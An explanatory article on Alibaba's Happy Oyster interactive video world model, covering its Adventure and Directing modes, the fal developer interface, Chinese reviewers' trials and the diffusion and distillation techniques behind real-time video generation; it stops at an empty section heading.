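# Happy Oyster, Alibaba's interactive world model

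## What Alibaba released, and what a world model is

Happy Oyster is an AI system from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that generates video in real time while a person steers it. The user supplies a written description or a picture, and the system produces a scene that the user can walk through with keyboard controls or redirect with instructions. Researchers call this kind of system an interactive video world model. Such a model predicts the next stretch of video from what has already appeared on screen and what the user does.

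Alibaba unveiled the system on 16 April 2026. In the announcement, Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing arm, said Alibaba Token Hub (ATH) had made it. ATH was a new business unit, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba moves onto Tencent’s turf with AI model for 3D video* (2026). Alibaba writes the name as one word, HappyOyster. According to *阿里又放大招！一句话，造一个能走进去的世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the name comes from the Shakespearean saying that the world is your oyster.

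The system had two modes at launch. In Wandering, the user creates a scene from text and images, then moves around in it in first-person or third-person view. Alibaba had renamed this mode Adventure by the time it released version 1.0 in June. In Directing, the user watches a scene unfold and uses text, voice or images to switch the camera angle, tell a character what to do or change the story.

Alibaba proposed using Happy Oyster for real-time film making, interactive drama and prototyping game concepts. Outlook Business, in *What Is Alibaba's Happy Oyster AI*, added examples from the company, including quick storyboards and short series in which viewers' choices shape the outcome. Most of this is draft work, so a director testing a shot or a designer testing a game idea can tolerate a short, imperfect video that would not satisfy someone who had paid for a finished game.

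The launch limits suited that kind of work. Alibaba Cloud's announcement promised up to three minutes of continuous 720p video in Directing mode and gave no limit for Wandering. Outlook Business, citing Alibaba, reported limits of three minutes at 480p or 720p in Directing and one minute at 480p, with sound, in Wandering. The same article describes Wandering as an endlessly expanding world. That description can be true despite the one-minute limit, since the system has no map with an edge, but a minute at walking pace covers only about eighty metres.

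*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of twenty video models from the following month, lists Happy Oyster at 1280 by 720 pixels, which seems to conflict with the 480p figure. But it also swaps the names of Happy Oyster's two modes, describing Directing as the one with keyboard controls, so its figure is weak evidence that Alibaba had raised the limit for Wandering.

Access was limited too. Alibaba opened the product as an early-access programme with a waiting list, and wider availability came later.

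### Finished clips and live video

Happy Oyster takes instructions while it generates video, and the picture changes in response. Alibaba contrasts this with ordinary video generators, where the user writes a prompt and waits for a clip. If the clip is wrong, the user can only change the prompt and generate another.

According to developer documentation from fal, a company that for a time sold access to Happy Oyster, the user's browser opens a live connection over WebRTC, a technology also used for video calls. Video arrives through this connection and plays in an ordinary web video player, while the user's commands travel the other way. When the session ends, the user can fetch a recording of what happened, but nobody could have ordered that clip in advance.

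Clip generators and world models are less distinct than the marketing suggests. To compare the two, Ying and colleagues used clip generators interactively. They took the last frame of one clip, added the next instruction as text, and asked for another clip that started from that frame. By repeating this, they could direct Kling 3.0, a commercial clip generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, one instruction at a time. However, the user has to wait for each clip and cannot change the instruction halfway through one. And if only the last frame passes from one clip to the next, anything out of sight in that frame is lost, so a character who has stepped behind a wall may look like a different person when they reappear.

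A live system cannot adjust earlier frames to fit what comes later, because the user has already seen them. A clip generator can, because it can work on the beginning and the end of a clip together.

### The definition, and one key press

Ying and colleagues define an interactive world model in a single line, which in plain notation reads:

o(t+1) ~ f( o(0), …, o(t) ; a(0), …, a(t) )

Here o is an observation, which for a video model is a frame, or single still picture. The action a is what the user does at that moment, and t counts the steps. The trained model, f, takes all the frames and actions so far and calculates how likely each possible next frame is. The sign ~ means "drawn from", because the model picks one of those possible frames.

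Suppose the user is standing on a forest path in first-person view and presses W to move forward. The opening picture is o(0) and the key press is a(0). Given these, a good model assigns high probability to next pictures in which the nearest trunks have slid a little towards the edges of the screen and the far end of the path looks slightly larger. It assigns very low probability to a picture in which the trees have changed places. The model then samples one of the likely pictures, which becomes o(1).

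The user keeps holding the key, so a(1) is W again. The model now has two frames, which together show the walker's speed. Nobody could tell from o(0) alone whether the walker was strolling or running. This is one reason the formula includes the whole history and not just the latest frame.

Now the user lets go of W and presses the left arrow, which turns the view. The model has to show a part of the forest that has never been on screen. The earlier frames don't determine what is there, so the model has to invent it. It draws from a range of possible scenes, so two sessions that begin with the same picture may show a stream in one and a cottage in the other. If the user then turns back to the right, the path should be where it was. The information needed to redraw it is in the early frames, so a model that has dropped them can only guess.

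The effect of a key depends on the view. In the scheme that Ying and colleagues use, W in third-person view makes the character walk forward, and the left arrow swings the camera around the character rather than turning the character's head. In Directing mode, the action is a sentence, such as "A giant robotic dinosaur suddenly appears", an example from fal's documentation. That sentence takes the place of a(t) in the formula.

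*How To Create Games With AI*, Heyn's guide for fal's customers, compares how a conventional video game and Happy Oyster handle the same key press. In the conventional game, the press goes to a game engine, software that keeps an explicit record of the game's state. The engine applies rules that programmers wrote by hand, updates the record, and draws a picture from it. In Happy Oyster, the press goes to a model that predicts what should come next and generates it. The formula has no entry for the player's position or for whether a door is locked, so a locked door stays locked only as long as the model keeps predicting that it will. Heyn, who works in marketing at fal and is enthusiastic about the product, concedes that these worlds do not yet have the consistency, control or depth of traditional games.

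The formula has no entry for three-dimensional shapes either, and the user receives video. fal's documentation describes video output, and the WBench testers downloaded video when they had finished a run. TanStack's *World Generation*, a guide for web developers, has separate entries for live worlds, which stream to a video player, and finished 3D worlds, which come as files of 3D data. Happy Oyster is among the live ones. Its scenes look deep for the same reason a film of a forest does: the picture changes as it would for a camera moving through real space. Much of the press coverage is misleading on this point. Bloomberg wrote that Happy Oyster "can create 3D environments and interactive videos", and Outlook Business used nearly the same words. CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Happy Oyster world model for real-time 3D creation* described dynamic three-dimensional environments, and Wallstreetcn's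 *Alibaba Unveils 3D World Model Happy Oyster* (2026) made the claim in its headline.

### Frames, noise and chunks

A few facts about digital video explain the form of the launch limits. Resolution is the number of dots, or pixels, in each frame. A 720p frame is normally 1280 by 720, or 921,600 pixels. Several of the models in WBench produce 480p frames of 832 by 480, or 399,360 pixels, less than half as many. Frame rate is the number of frames shown per second. Genie 3, Google DeepMind's interactive world model, runs at 24 frames per second, according to Ying and colleagues, and Skywork's Matrix-Game 3.0 reaches 40.

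Alibaba did not give a frame rate for Happy Oyster in its announcement. At 24 frames per second, a three-minute session would need 4,320 frames. To keep up with the viewer, the system would have to finish a frame every 42 milliseconds on average. A delay that nobody would notice in a clip generator would freeze the screen.

Most current video generators use diffusion. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real images or video and train a neural network to estimate the noise so that it can be removed. To generate something new, the system starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time, until a clean picture is left. The network also receives the prompt, which steers the result towards what the user asked for. For video, the network usually cleans up a whole block of frames together. This helps keep the frames consistent, but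 no frame is ready until the block is nearly done.

Autoregressive generation means making a sequence piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. Chatbots write text this way, a fragment of a word at a time. A video model can do the same with single frames or with groups of frames, called chunks. Matrix-Game 2.0, an earlier model from Skywork, produces a first chunk of 57 frames and then chunks of 40.

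Diffusion and autoregression combine easily because a model can use diffusion to generate each chunk of video and autoregression to generate the chunks in order. Matrix-Game starts each chunk as noise, removes the noise using the earlier video and the user's commands as a guide, outputs the chunk, and starts on the next.

This design can delay the response to a user's commands. A chunk of 40 frames lasts about 1.7 seconds at 24 frames per second. If the model fixes its commands at the start of each chunk, a key press that arrives just afterwards has to wait for the next one. Errors can also accumulate, because each chunk builds on the model's own earlier output. A smudged face in one chunk, for example, becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers call the resulting gradual decline in quality "drift".

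How much of this applies to Happy Oyster has to be partly inferred, because Alibaba appears to have published no technical paper on it. The company has said that the model has a "natively multimodal architecture", learned from long videos, and takes text, images and movement commands directly as input. CnTechPost describes it as a streaming model that generates sound and picture together. It almost certainly uses some form of autoregressive generation, because a system that shows video while the user is still deciding what to do next must produce that video in order. It probably also uses diffusion, but this is a guess. All nine openly available models that WBench tested with camera or keyboard control use diffusion, but Ying and colleagues could not list an architecture for Happy Oyster, and a closed system may differ from the open ones.

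### Where the idea came from

The idea of a world model is older than AI video. According to Ying and colleagues, traditional world models compressed each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and learned how that list changed after each action. They did not predict pictures. Such a model can help a machine plan. For example, a robot can try out a movement in the model before making it, and nobody needs to look at the result.

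Video generators changed this by making it practical to predict the picture itself. Some early systems were built for robotics and driving. UniSim and IRASim simulated robots handling objects, and GAIA-1 and Vista simulated the road ahead of a car. The video was meant to stand in for the real world, where mistakes are expensive.

Two developments in 2024 brought the idea closer to games and film. Google DeepMind presented Genie, which it described as a model for generative interactive environments and which was interactive from the first version. Genie 2 followed the same year and Genie 3 in 2025. OpenAI published a report on Sora, a video generator that returned finished clips. The report's title, *Video generation models as world simulators*, suggested that a system learns something about how the world works by learning to generate convincing video.

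That suggestion is still disputed, but the WBench results offer it some support. Ying and colleagues scored each model on whether its videos obeyed everyday physics. The nine models that take text instructions (eight general video generators and an interactive world model called YUME 1.5) averaged 67.0 out of 100, while the models with keyboard control averaged 61.7. Across all twenty models, the physics score rose and fell with picture quality and had almost no relation to how accurately a model followed movement commands. Broad training on video therefore seems to bring some physical plausibility, but developers have to train models separately to follow the controls.

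## Building a world and steering it

A user has to create a Happy Oyster world before walking through it or directing it. fal's developer documentation describes each step, although fal no longer supports the model. The documentation is for programmers whose software sends requests to Happy Oyster. Someone using a finished website only fills in a form and presses keys, and the software turns these into requests.

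### Choosing what goes in

The user first chooses a mode. Each world belongs to either Adventure or Directing, and the two take different settings.

| Input | Adventure | Directing |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Needed, unless the user describes scene and character separately | Needed for a simple world |
| View | First or third person | No setting needed |
| Opening picture | Optional | Optional |
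| Separate scene and character | Text and pictures for each | Not offered |
| Resolution | No setting needed | 480p or 720p |
| Camera movement | Not offered | Stable or Fast |
| Storytelling style | Not offered | Calm, Normal or Dramatic |
| Script | Not offered | Up to 45 acts |

fal's *Happy Oyster*, a reference page for the same service, lists the mode as the only required input, and its shortest example sends only the mode. But according to the notes on individual inputs, Adventure mode also requires a view and Directing mode also requires a resolution, so a developer who copied the example would probably get an error.

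fal's sample prompt is "A detective adventure in a rainy cyberpunk city". Suppose a user types this, picks Adventure and chooses first-person view. That is enough. The user has supplied no picture, so the system makes one and returns it as the first frame.

A user can upload a first frame instead. The image determines details that a sentence often leaves out, such as how wide the street is, where the light comes from and whether the city looks like a photograph or a cartoon. In third-person view, it also determines the character's clothes and build. The user can add more reference images or use an existing world as a template.

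Adventure also lets users who have no picture of their character in the setting describe the scene and the character separately, with the option of attaching an image to each. For the detective story, these might be a photograph of an alley and a portrait of a woman in a grey coat. fal doesn't explain how the system combines them, but presumably the system makes an opening picture of the woman standing in the alley.

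Directing gives the user more control over the story. Besides the camera and style settings, it accepts a structured script, which fal describes as a list of subjects followed by up to 45 acts. A user might list a detective and a barman as subjects, then write one act in which the detective comes in and another in which the barman hides a letter. fal doesn't say how long an act lasts, but four seconds is a reasonable guess, because 45 four-second acts would last exactly three minutes, the limit Alibaba announced for Directing, and users can rewind in four-second steps.

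Another setting makes the style of "generated events" either normal or dramatic. The name suggests that the system sometimes starts events the user didn't request, but fal doesn't say when.

Before the build starts, an automatic safety checker screens the prompt and any reference images. The check is on by default, and authorised customers can ask for a more relaxed one. fal's documentation doesn't list what the checker rejects.

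The build then takes about 30 to 120 seconds. The developer's software checks every few seconds until the world is ready or the build has failed. Heyn's guide to making games on fal initially promises a custom game in under 60 seconds, but later tells readers to expect "a couple of minutes" when they press the button. The longer figure is safer for planning.

When the build ends, the software receives a title, an opening picture and an identifier for the world. If the world is a city, the system generates its streets later, as video, when somebody walks down them.

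### Coming back to a saved world

The detective city stays available after the user leaves, and anyone with its identifier can enter it another day. fal calls each visit a "travel". Every travel is a new live session with its own temporary access credentials and its own recording at the end. If a session expires because the browser has lost contact, the user can't resume it and has to start a new one.

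It is less clear how much of a world carries over between visits. The world record that fal documents contains the prompt, the first frame, the title, the mode, the name of the model that created the world and two dates. It does not include the places a visitor explored or the changes they made. If Alibaba stores nothing more, the saved world is only a starting point, and two visitors who take the same route could see different places.

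That makes the popular option to share a world by link less impressive than it sounds. In *我把昨晚的梦输入AI，它居然直接把我拉进去玩儿了一把？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that friends who clicked the link would see the complete world. They would get the same opening, but the reviewer didn't report testing whether they would find the same places.

### Walking through the detective city

A command in Adventure has three parts. Translation moves the user through the scene, rotation turns the view, and interaction covers whatever else the user does there. fal's example shows only a few values: "Front" for walking forward, "Mouse_Right" for turning right, and "None" for any unused part.

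According to Heyn, players walk with the W, A, S and D keys, look around with the arrow keys, sprint with Shift, jump with Space and fight with F. The walking keys must correspond to translation and the arrow keys to rotation. Jumping and fighting probably count as interaction, but fal's example leaves that part at "None" throughout.

The software sends a command only when the user's input changes. If the user holds W for ten seconds, the software sends one message when the key is pressed and another when it is released. The forward command stays in effect between the two messages.

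Here is how seven seconds in the detective city might go, with interaction set to "None" all the way through.

| Time | The user | Command | What has to change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Presses W | Front, no rotation | Shop fronts grow and slide towards the edges of the screen | The order of the shops and the lettering on their signs |
| 3 s | Also turns right | Front, Mouse_Right | The scene sweeps left and new buildings enter from the right | The shape of every building still in view |
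| 5 s | Lets go of W | No translation, Mouse_Right | The approach stops but the sweep continues | The distance to each building |
| 7 s | Stops turning | None for every part | The view comes to rest | The street as it looked when the turn ended |

The row for five seconds is a harder test than it looks, because turning changes the view differently from walking. Near objects cross a walking person's view faster than distant ones, but when the person stands still and only turns, everything straight ahead moves past at the same rate, near or far. If the model kept sliding the lamp post against the wall behind it, the detective would still seem to be drifting sideways.

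After seven seconds the user stops giving input and the commands are all "None", but the picture shouldn't freeze. Rain should go on falling, and a passing car should finish crossing the junction.

Only four messages went out in this time. At 24 frames per second, the model would have had to produce 168 frames from them. The messages don't mention rain, cars or lettering, so those must come from the prompt, the earlier frames and what the model learned in training.

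In third-person view, Happy Oyster also has to show the character's body. The detective's feet have to move in step with the pavement, and the camera has to follow without passing through her. An attack is even harder because the right result depends on what is in front of her. The same key press should hit a man within reach and miss one across the street. A game engine would calculate the distance, but Happy Oyster has to produce a believable outcome from the picture.

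### Directing a quarrel

In Directing, 量子位's reviewer began with a prompt for two people arguing fiercely, face to face, on a stage. After about twenty seconds, the reviewer instructed the model to have them suddenly let go of their anger and hug each other tightly.

The reviewer reports that the two characters' expressions softened first, then their bodies turned from confrontation towards each other, and finally they hugged. Their facial features, clothes, build and hair stayed the same throughout, as did the stage.

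This example shows what the mode demands. The instruction describes only an end state, so the model has to work out how to get there from the frame on screen. Having the actors jump straight from shouting to hugging would have followed the instruction but ruined the scene. The model also has to keep everything the instruction doesn't mention the same. A hug makes this difficult because each actor hides part of the other, and a sleeve that disappears behind someone's back has to be the same colour when it reappears.

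The robotic dinosaur in fal's example appears suddenly, so the model doesn't need to generate a gradual transition. It does have to place the dinosaur, scale it to fit the surroundings and light it like the rest of the scene. It should probably also make any people nearby react, although that isn't in the prompt.

The safety checker screens these live instructions by default, as it does the original prompt. The system then returns a value showing whether it accepted the instruction. Acceptance presumably means that the text got through, since the value can't show whether the video will match it.

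In Directing, the user can also pause, resume and rewind, as in a video player. Pausing matters more than it does in a film, because the story otherwise continues while the user types.

To rewind, the user first pauses and then gives a time in seconds. The system rounds this down to the start of a four-second block, which may reflect how the model generates video. If the reviewer had let the hug run to the 32-second mark and then asked to return to 19 seconds, just before the new instruction, the video would have resumed at 16 seconds. The system's reply gives the actual resume time, so the software can show the user that they have gone back a little further than they asked.

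The reviewer could now type something else, perhaps that one of the two walks off the stage. The model has to keep the remaining sixteen seconds of the quarrel, including the faces and costumes, and drop everything that came after. An actor who still looked forgiving would be showing a mood from the discarded scene.

新智元 describes branching as one of the main additions in version 1.0. It reports that the system keeps the original version when the user goes back, and that the user can start several stories from the same point. fal's documentation has no separate command for branching. Developers can create a branch by rewinding and sending a different instruction, but if fal's service doesn't save the first version, they would need another way to keep it.

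Rewinding might also change a scene when the user doesn't want it to. A user who goes back to 16 seconds and resumes without a new instruction could get a slightly different quarrel, unless the system also restores the random choices it made the first time.

### The recording

When the user ends the travel, the system puts together a replay. This can take a while, so the software again has to keep checking until the file is ready. The replay comes in four versions, with or without a watermark and with or without the user's instructions. The versions with instructions would help a director see which sentence produced which change.

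If no video arrived during the visit, the software can mark the travel as failed, and there is no replay. Otherwise the user gets an ordinary video. Viewers can't turn the camera or go through a door that the original visitor walked past. To do that, they have to return to the saved world and start a new session.

### What Chinese reviewers tried

Alibaba released version 1.0 on 17 June 2026, with more actions than the version it showed in April. Users could now sprint, crouch, attack, jump, use weapons and drive vehicles. 新智元 published a trial the same day, and 量子位 published one two days later. According to 新智元, an Adventure session could last more than a minute.

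新智元 began with a scene of two muscular men in an underground boxing gym. The outlet says that punches, jumps and dodges followed the controls in real time, and that the opponent staggered backwards when punched. When a character used a torch in a dungeon, the lighting changed to match. In another scene, the user had a character open the door of a vintage car, get in and drive away.

The car is the most demanding of these. Before the character gets in, the forward key should make the character walk. Afterwards, it should move the car with the character inside, while the street stays where it was. 新智元 reports that the sequence worked, but doesn't say how many attempts it took or how well the car steered.

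The outlet also sent an explorer across a snowy ridge, where each step left a footprint and threw up powder. Snow is a sensible test because the character's actions have to leave marks on the scene. The report doesn't cover the harder test of whether the footprints are still there when the explorer turns round and walks back. A last Adventure scene, a miniature clay-animation-style kitchen, showed that the controls could work in a world that looked nothing like a photograph.

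量子位's reviewer tried to recreate a dream about skateboarding down a city avenue. The skateboarder went forward, changed direction, sped up, jumped and did an ollie, a trick in which rider and board leave the ground together. The reviewer then uploaded a picture of a boy in a meadow, in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The boy ran, swung a sword and jumped. He bent his knees on landing, and the camera rose and dipped with him.

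The reviewer repeated the meadow scene several times and saw the boy take different poses depending on the angle of the action. The reviewer took this as proof that the model was generating the movement, not playing stored animations. It is some evidence, but game engines can also blend stored animations with varying results. Alibaba's description of the product is stronger evidence that the movement is generated.

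More unusually, the available actions depended on the scene. In the meadow, the user could walk the boy up to a horse-drawn carriage and have him mount a horse and ride. In a world with a car, the user could operate the headlights and horn. This would help explain why fal's commands include a general slot for interaction. A fixed list of keys could stay short if the system matched some of them to objects in the scene.

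新智元 claims that buttons and ordinary language share one interface in the model, and that Alibaba did not have to define a set of actions in advance. Its example is an attack that knocks a character down, raises dust and shakes a wine glass off a table. That example comes from the outlet's explanation of the technology, but in its boxing trial the visible result of a punch was a stagger.

新智元 demonstrated Directing with a conversation with a digital person whose face the user could adjust, a melodrama about a domineering boss, a palace drama with cats, and an anime character changing outfits. 量子位 tried a first-person romance, in which the other character looks at the viewer in close-up, and then the quarrel on stage. Both outlets say users can attach a picture to fix a character's appearance, and 新智元 says the appearance then holds for three minutes.

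Neither outlet reported a single failure, such as an ignored command, a hand with six fingers or a car driving through a wall. That is hard to believe for a system of this kind, and there are good reasons to treat the articles as promotion. 新智元's ends with the website's address and tells readers that they will get free credits for logging in each day. Both articles explain the technology with the same images, a note passed on in a relay race and an identity card for each character, and both imagine one story splitting into ten. They probably draw on the same material supplied by Alibaba, so their agreement is weak evidence.

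The choice of scenes also favoured the product. In July, IT之家's *阿里“快乐生蚝”上线，一句话生成可玩世界* (2026) relayed Alibaba's announcement that in Directing the model did best with digital companions, drama and stage scenes, and first-person experiences. Most of the Directing trials from June fall into one of those groups. They show that Happy Oyster could do these things at least once in front of a reviewer, but they don't show how often it succeeds. They also leave out scenes that Alibaba would have had less reason to recommend, such as a crowd in which a dozen people each need separate instructions.

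### Three games from a seller

There is a different commercial interest behind Heyn's guide, since fal was selling access to the model when the guide came out. But the guide prints its prompts and settings in full, so readers can see what went into each game.

Heyn's three examples are an open-world action game, a car race and a cartoon kart race, all in third-person view. For each, Heyn makes an opening picture with an image generator, then uploads it to Happy Oyster as the first frame and reuses the image prompt as the world description. Much of what looks good in the opening seconds therefore comes from the image generator.

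The action game has two versions. For one, set in San Francisco, Heyn combined three reference images: a game scene for the camera position, a street for the location, and a photograph of two men to replace the vehicle in the game scene. Heyn's main tip is to ask for a camera close behind the character's shoulder. This makes sense because the character is about to walk away from the camera, and if the opening picture showed a face, the model would first have to turn the character round.

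The prompt also asks for cars that brake, cyclists who weave through traffic and pedestrians who react to the players. Heyn doesn't report whether the pedestrians reacted, and the guide doesn't explain how one set of keys controls two men walking side by side. The other version, set in Miami, needed no reference photographs. Its prompt rules out weapons and violence, although the guide lists F as the key for fighting. The guide doesn't report what pressing F does in this version.

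The prompt for the car race, which Heyn called Frozen Velocity, puts an orange supercar on a mountain road with an avalanche ahead. In the kart race, a small bear rides a futuristic motorcycle along a track of coloured glass. Heyn says both use the same method as the action game, but doesn't describe how either vehicle handled. The guide prints the same game ID for both races, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

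Heyn reports no failure in any particular game. The guide concedes in general terms that such worlds fall short of ordinary games, and because it comes from a seller, that concession is stronger evidence than its praise. The concession is also hard to reconcile with 量子位's verdict that the controls feel quite close to those of a big-budget game.

The kart race illustrates what "game" means in the guide. Its prompt specifies a small map on the right of the screen and a lap counter that reads "3/3", so the counter shows the final lap from the start. The prompt describes only how the counter looks, and nothing in the setup tells the system to count laps or end the race. Heyn doesn't say what the counter showed after the bear completed a lap.

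## Generating video fast enough to respond

Happy Oyster had to generate the quarrel on stage and the skateboarder's jump about as fast as the reviewers watched them. Alibaba has said little about how the model does this. Alibaba Cloud calls the architecture "natively multimodal", which usually means that one network learned from several kinds of data together. The company says the long training videos taught the model how physical situations change.

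Alibaba has not disclosed how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the network has, how much video it learned from, how many rounds of noise removal it uses or which chips run it. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve interactive world models but left Happy Oyster's size, chunk length and generation speed blank, even though several of the researchers work at AMAP, Alibaba's mapping business. It lists Happy Oyster's output as 1296 by 720 pixels at 24 frames per second. The researchers steered with keyboard commands, so this is better evidence than WBench's that Adventure had moved up from 480p, although the system might generate a smaller picture and enlarge it.

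Researchers have published many similar systems, which show how such a model can work. Happy Oyster may differ from them at any step.

### From key press to picture

A few seconds of video contain too many pixels for a large network to handle directly, so these systems use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns frames into a much smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and the decoder turns latents back into frames. In the speed tests of *Hydra-0* (2026), a world model for robotics, 81 frames of 832 by 480 pixels became 21 latent frames. The first latent frame holds one video frame and each of the others holds four. The generator splits every latent frame into a 30 by 52 grid of patches, so it handles 32,760 patches instead of 32 million pixels.

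The generator then makes each chunk by diffusion, working on latents instead of pixels. It estimates the clean version, mixes in fresh noise at a lower level than before, and estimates again. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses four rounds, at noise levels of 1000, 750, 500 and 250 on a scale of 1000.

Within the network, a mechanism called attention lets each patch draw information from other patches. An ordinary video generator lets every patch draw on the whole clip, including later frames. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, restrict this. If k is the number of latent frames in a chunk and the count starts at zero, frame i may draw on frame j only when

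floor(j/k) ≤ floor(i/k)

where "floor" means rounding down. With three latent frames to a chunk, frame 4 belongs to the second chunk. It can use frame 5, which comes later but is in the same chunk, and everything before that. It can't use frame 6, because the third chunk doesn't exist yet.

Attention needs two sets of numbers for each patch: a key, which determines how relevant the patch is to others, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. Finished chunks no longer change, so the system can calculate their keys and values once and keep them in a cache. Huang and colleagues generated ten-second videos at 4.6 frames per second when they recalculated these numbers as the video moved forward, and at 16.1 when they used a cache that dropped its oldest entries.

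Dropping entries keeps the speed steady however long the session lasts, but the model loses direct access to the early frames unless a separate memory restores it. Dropping entries also caused severe flicker at first, because the model had always had the opening latent frame available in training. That frame has unusual statistics because it encodes only one image. Huang and colleagues fixed the flicker by hiding the first chunk in training whenever the model generated the last one.

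The user's command has to enter before the first round of noise removal. *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (ABot-World Team, 2026) describes a simple method for this, used in AMAP's world model ABot-World-0. The system writes the command for each video frame as a list of eight entries, each one or zero, for the W, A, S and D keys and four camera keys. If the detective walked forward while turning right, the W and right-turn entries would be one and the other six zero. Because a latent frame covers four video frames, the system joins four of these lists into 32 numbers. A small network converts them to a grid that matches the grid of patches, and the generator adds the two together.

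Other models translate the key presses first. Xu and colleagues report that in their tests they converted key presses into camera positions for LingBot-World, from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and into written captions for Yume 1.5. Alibaba says Happy Oyster takes movement commands directly as input, which would fit more than one of these methods.

After the last round, the decoder turns the chunk's latents into frames and the server sends them to the user. Meanwhile, the generator runs once more on the clean latents to produce new cache entries, and the next chunk begins.

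### Cutting fifty rounds to four

Ordinary diffusion is much too slow for interactive video. Huang and colleagues timed the small version of Wan2.1, an open video generator from Alibaba, on one H100, a powerful Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) for data centres. A five-second clip took 103 seconds to generate, or 0.78 frames per second.

Much of that time goes to running the network repeatedly. A standard generator of this type removes noise in about fifty rounds and runs the network twice in each, once with the prompt and once without, to strengthen the prompt's effect. That makes about a hundred runs. A model that needs only four rounds, with one run in each, makes five runs in total, including one for the cache.

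The number of rounds varies widely among published world models. *MemoBench* (2026), a test of memory in video models, ran the basic version of LingBot-World with 70 rounds, a fast version of Tencent's HY-WorldPlay with four, and Matrix-Game with three. Matrix-Game 3.5 still uses three, according to *WorldMemBench* (2026). The fastest models have few rounds left to cut, so further gains in speed probably have to come mostly from other changes.

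Engineers can't stop a normal diffusion model after four steps, because an estimate made from heavy noise looks blurred. It is roughly an average of all the pictures that could be under the noise. The model normally avoids the blur by taking many small steps, so a fast model has to learn to take large ones. It learns this through distillation, which trains a fast student model to imitate a slow teacher.

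One method relies on the fact that a diffusion model can run without fresh randomness. Each starting noise then leads along a fixed path to one finished video. Engineers record points along the teacher's paths and train the student to jump from any of them straight to the end. The ABot-World Team minimises the average of

|| f(z_s, s, C) − z_0 ||²

Here z_s is a latent at noise level s, z_0 is the clean latent at the end of the same path, and C contains the past frames, the user's commands, the prompt and any reference pictures. The student's guess is f, and the double bars denote its distance from the right answer. The method doesn't need many paths; Yin and colleagues recorded 1,000, and Huang and colleagues recorded 16,000.

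Researchers have disagreed about which teacher to use. Yin and colleagues recorded paths from a teacher that could see the whole clip. *Causal Forcing* argues that this gives the student an impossible task. Whether a car in the teacher's video turns left or right may depend partly on the noise in later frames, which the student never receives. The same input then has several right answers, and a student that minimises squared error learns their average, which blurs the possible positions of the car together.

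But a teacher that sees only past frames makes worse video. When Yin and colleagues used one for their main training stage, the student scored 61.7 for frame quality, against 64.4 with a teacher that saw every frame. ABot-World-0 learns the jumps from a teacher that sees only past frames, then a teacher that sees every frame evaluates its videos in the last stage of training.

### Training on the model's own output

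A fast model can still be unusable if its video drifts as small errors build up. The simplest way to train an autoregressive video model is to give it real past frames and ask for the next chunk. Those frames are clean, but when the model generates video, it has to continue from its own imperfect output. If the wet street in the detective city comes out slightly too orange, the model has to continue from an orange street, which it never did in training. It may treat the colour as part of the scene and add a little more. Huang and colleagues found that videos from models trained this way typically became oversaturated or oversharpened as they went on.

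Adding noise to the past frames during training helps somewhat, but random noise differs from the mistakes a model typically makes. Huang and colleagues have the model generate during training exactly as it will in use. It starts with an empty cache, makes the first chunk, stores it, makes the second from what it stored, and continues to the end of a five-second video. The training program then judges the whole video at once.

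Training this way could take a lot of memory, because training normally has to keep a record of every calculation. Huang and colleagues keep the record only for the last round of noise removal in each chunk. They stop at a randomly chosen round each time, so that all four rounds get trained. One version took about an hour and a half to train on 64 H100s and needed no real video, because it learned from an existing generator.

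That version uses an objective called distribution matching distillation. It minimises the average, over noise levels t, of

KL( p_student,t || p_real,t )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The two here are the student's videos and real videos, both with noise added. Nobody can calculate this directly for video, but its gradient, which shows how to adjust the student, has a usable form:

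gradient = − average of [ ( s_real(x_t, t) − s_fake(x_t, t) ) · ∂x/∂θ ]

The student's finished video is x, and x_t is that video with noise added. The student's parameters are θ, and ∂x/∂θ describes how the video changes as those parameters change. A fixed diffusion model gives s_real, the direction that would make the noisy video more like real video. A second model, which keeps learning from the student's latest output, gives s_fake, the direction that would make the noisy video more like the student's usual output.

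If the student makes too many orange streets, s_real points towards natural colour and s_fake points towards orange. Subtracting s_fake from s_real gives a strong push away from orange. When the student's range of videos matches the real range, the two terms cancel and the push disappears.

The results support the explanation about past frames. Huang and colleagues compared three students that all used four rounds and this objective. They used VBench, an automatic test of video quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

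| Past frames in training | Three latent frames at a time | One latent frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real, with noise added | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Generating one latent frame at a time lengthens the chain of predictions, so errors have more chances to build up. The students trained on real frames got worse under this setup, while the one trained on its own output barely changed. The gain was in quality rather than speed, since an earlier model by Yin and colleagues with the same base network also ran at 17 frames per second but scored lower, at 81.20.

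Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the objective reduces variety. It penalises a student model heavily for making video that real footage would rarely contain, but only lightly for leaving out some kinds of real video. In a world model, users could therefore tend to find similar things around different street corners.

Training on five-second videos also leaves later faults uncorrected. *LongForcing* (2026), from AMAP and Tsinghua University, shows mathematically that a long video can be flawed even if every short stretch of it is perfect. For example, a woman might walk behind a wall in a grey coat and come out ten seconds later in a blue one. No five-second stretch would contain both coats, so every stretch could look flawless. The method extends the judged videos from 81 or 121 frames to 321, about 20 seconds at 16 frames per second, and uses a teacher trained on long sequences. In one-minute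 first-person tests, this raised the score for following commands by 23.9 points.

To save memory, the usual training method treats the cache as fixed, so it can't use an error in the fifth chunk to correct what the model stored after the second. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) identifies the missing link between chunks as a limit on learning, and *dKV Forcing* (2026) trains the stored information itself.

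Alibaba's emphasis on long videos makes sense, because a model trained only on short clips has little basis for predicting what a scene should look like after a minute. But Alibaba hasn't said how long its training videos are, or whether Happy Oyster trains on its own output.

### How long a command has to wait

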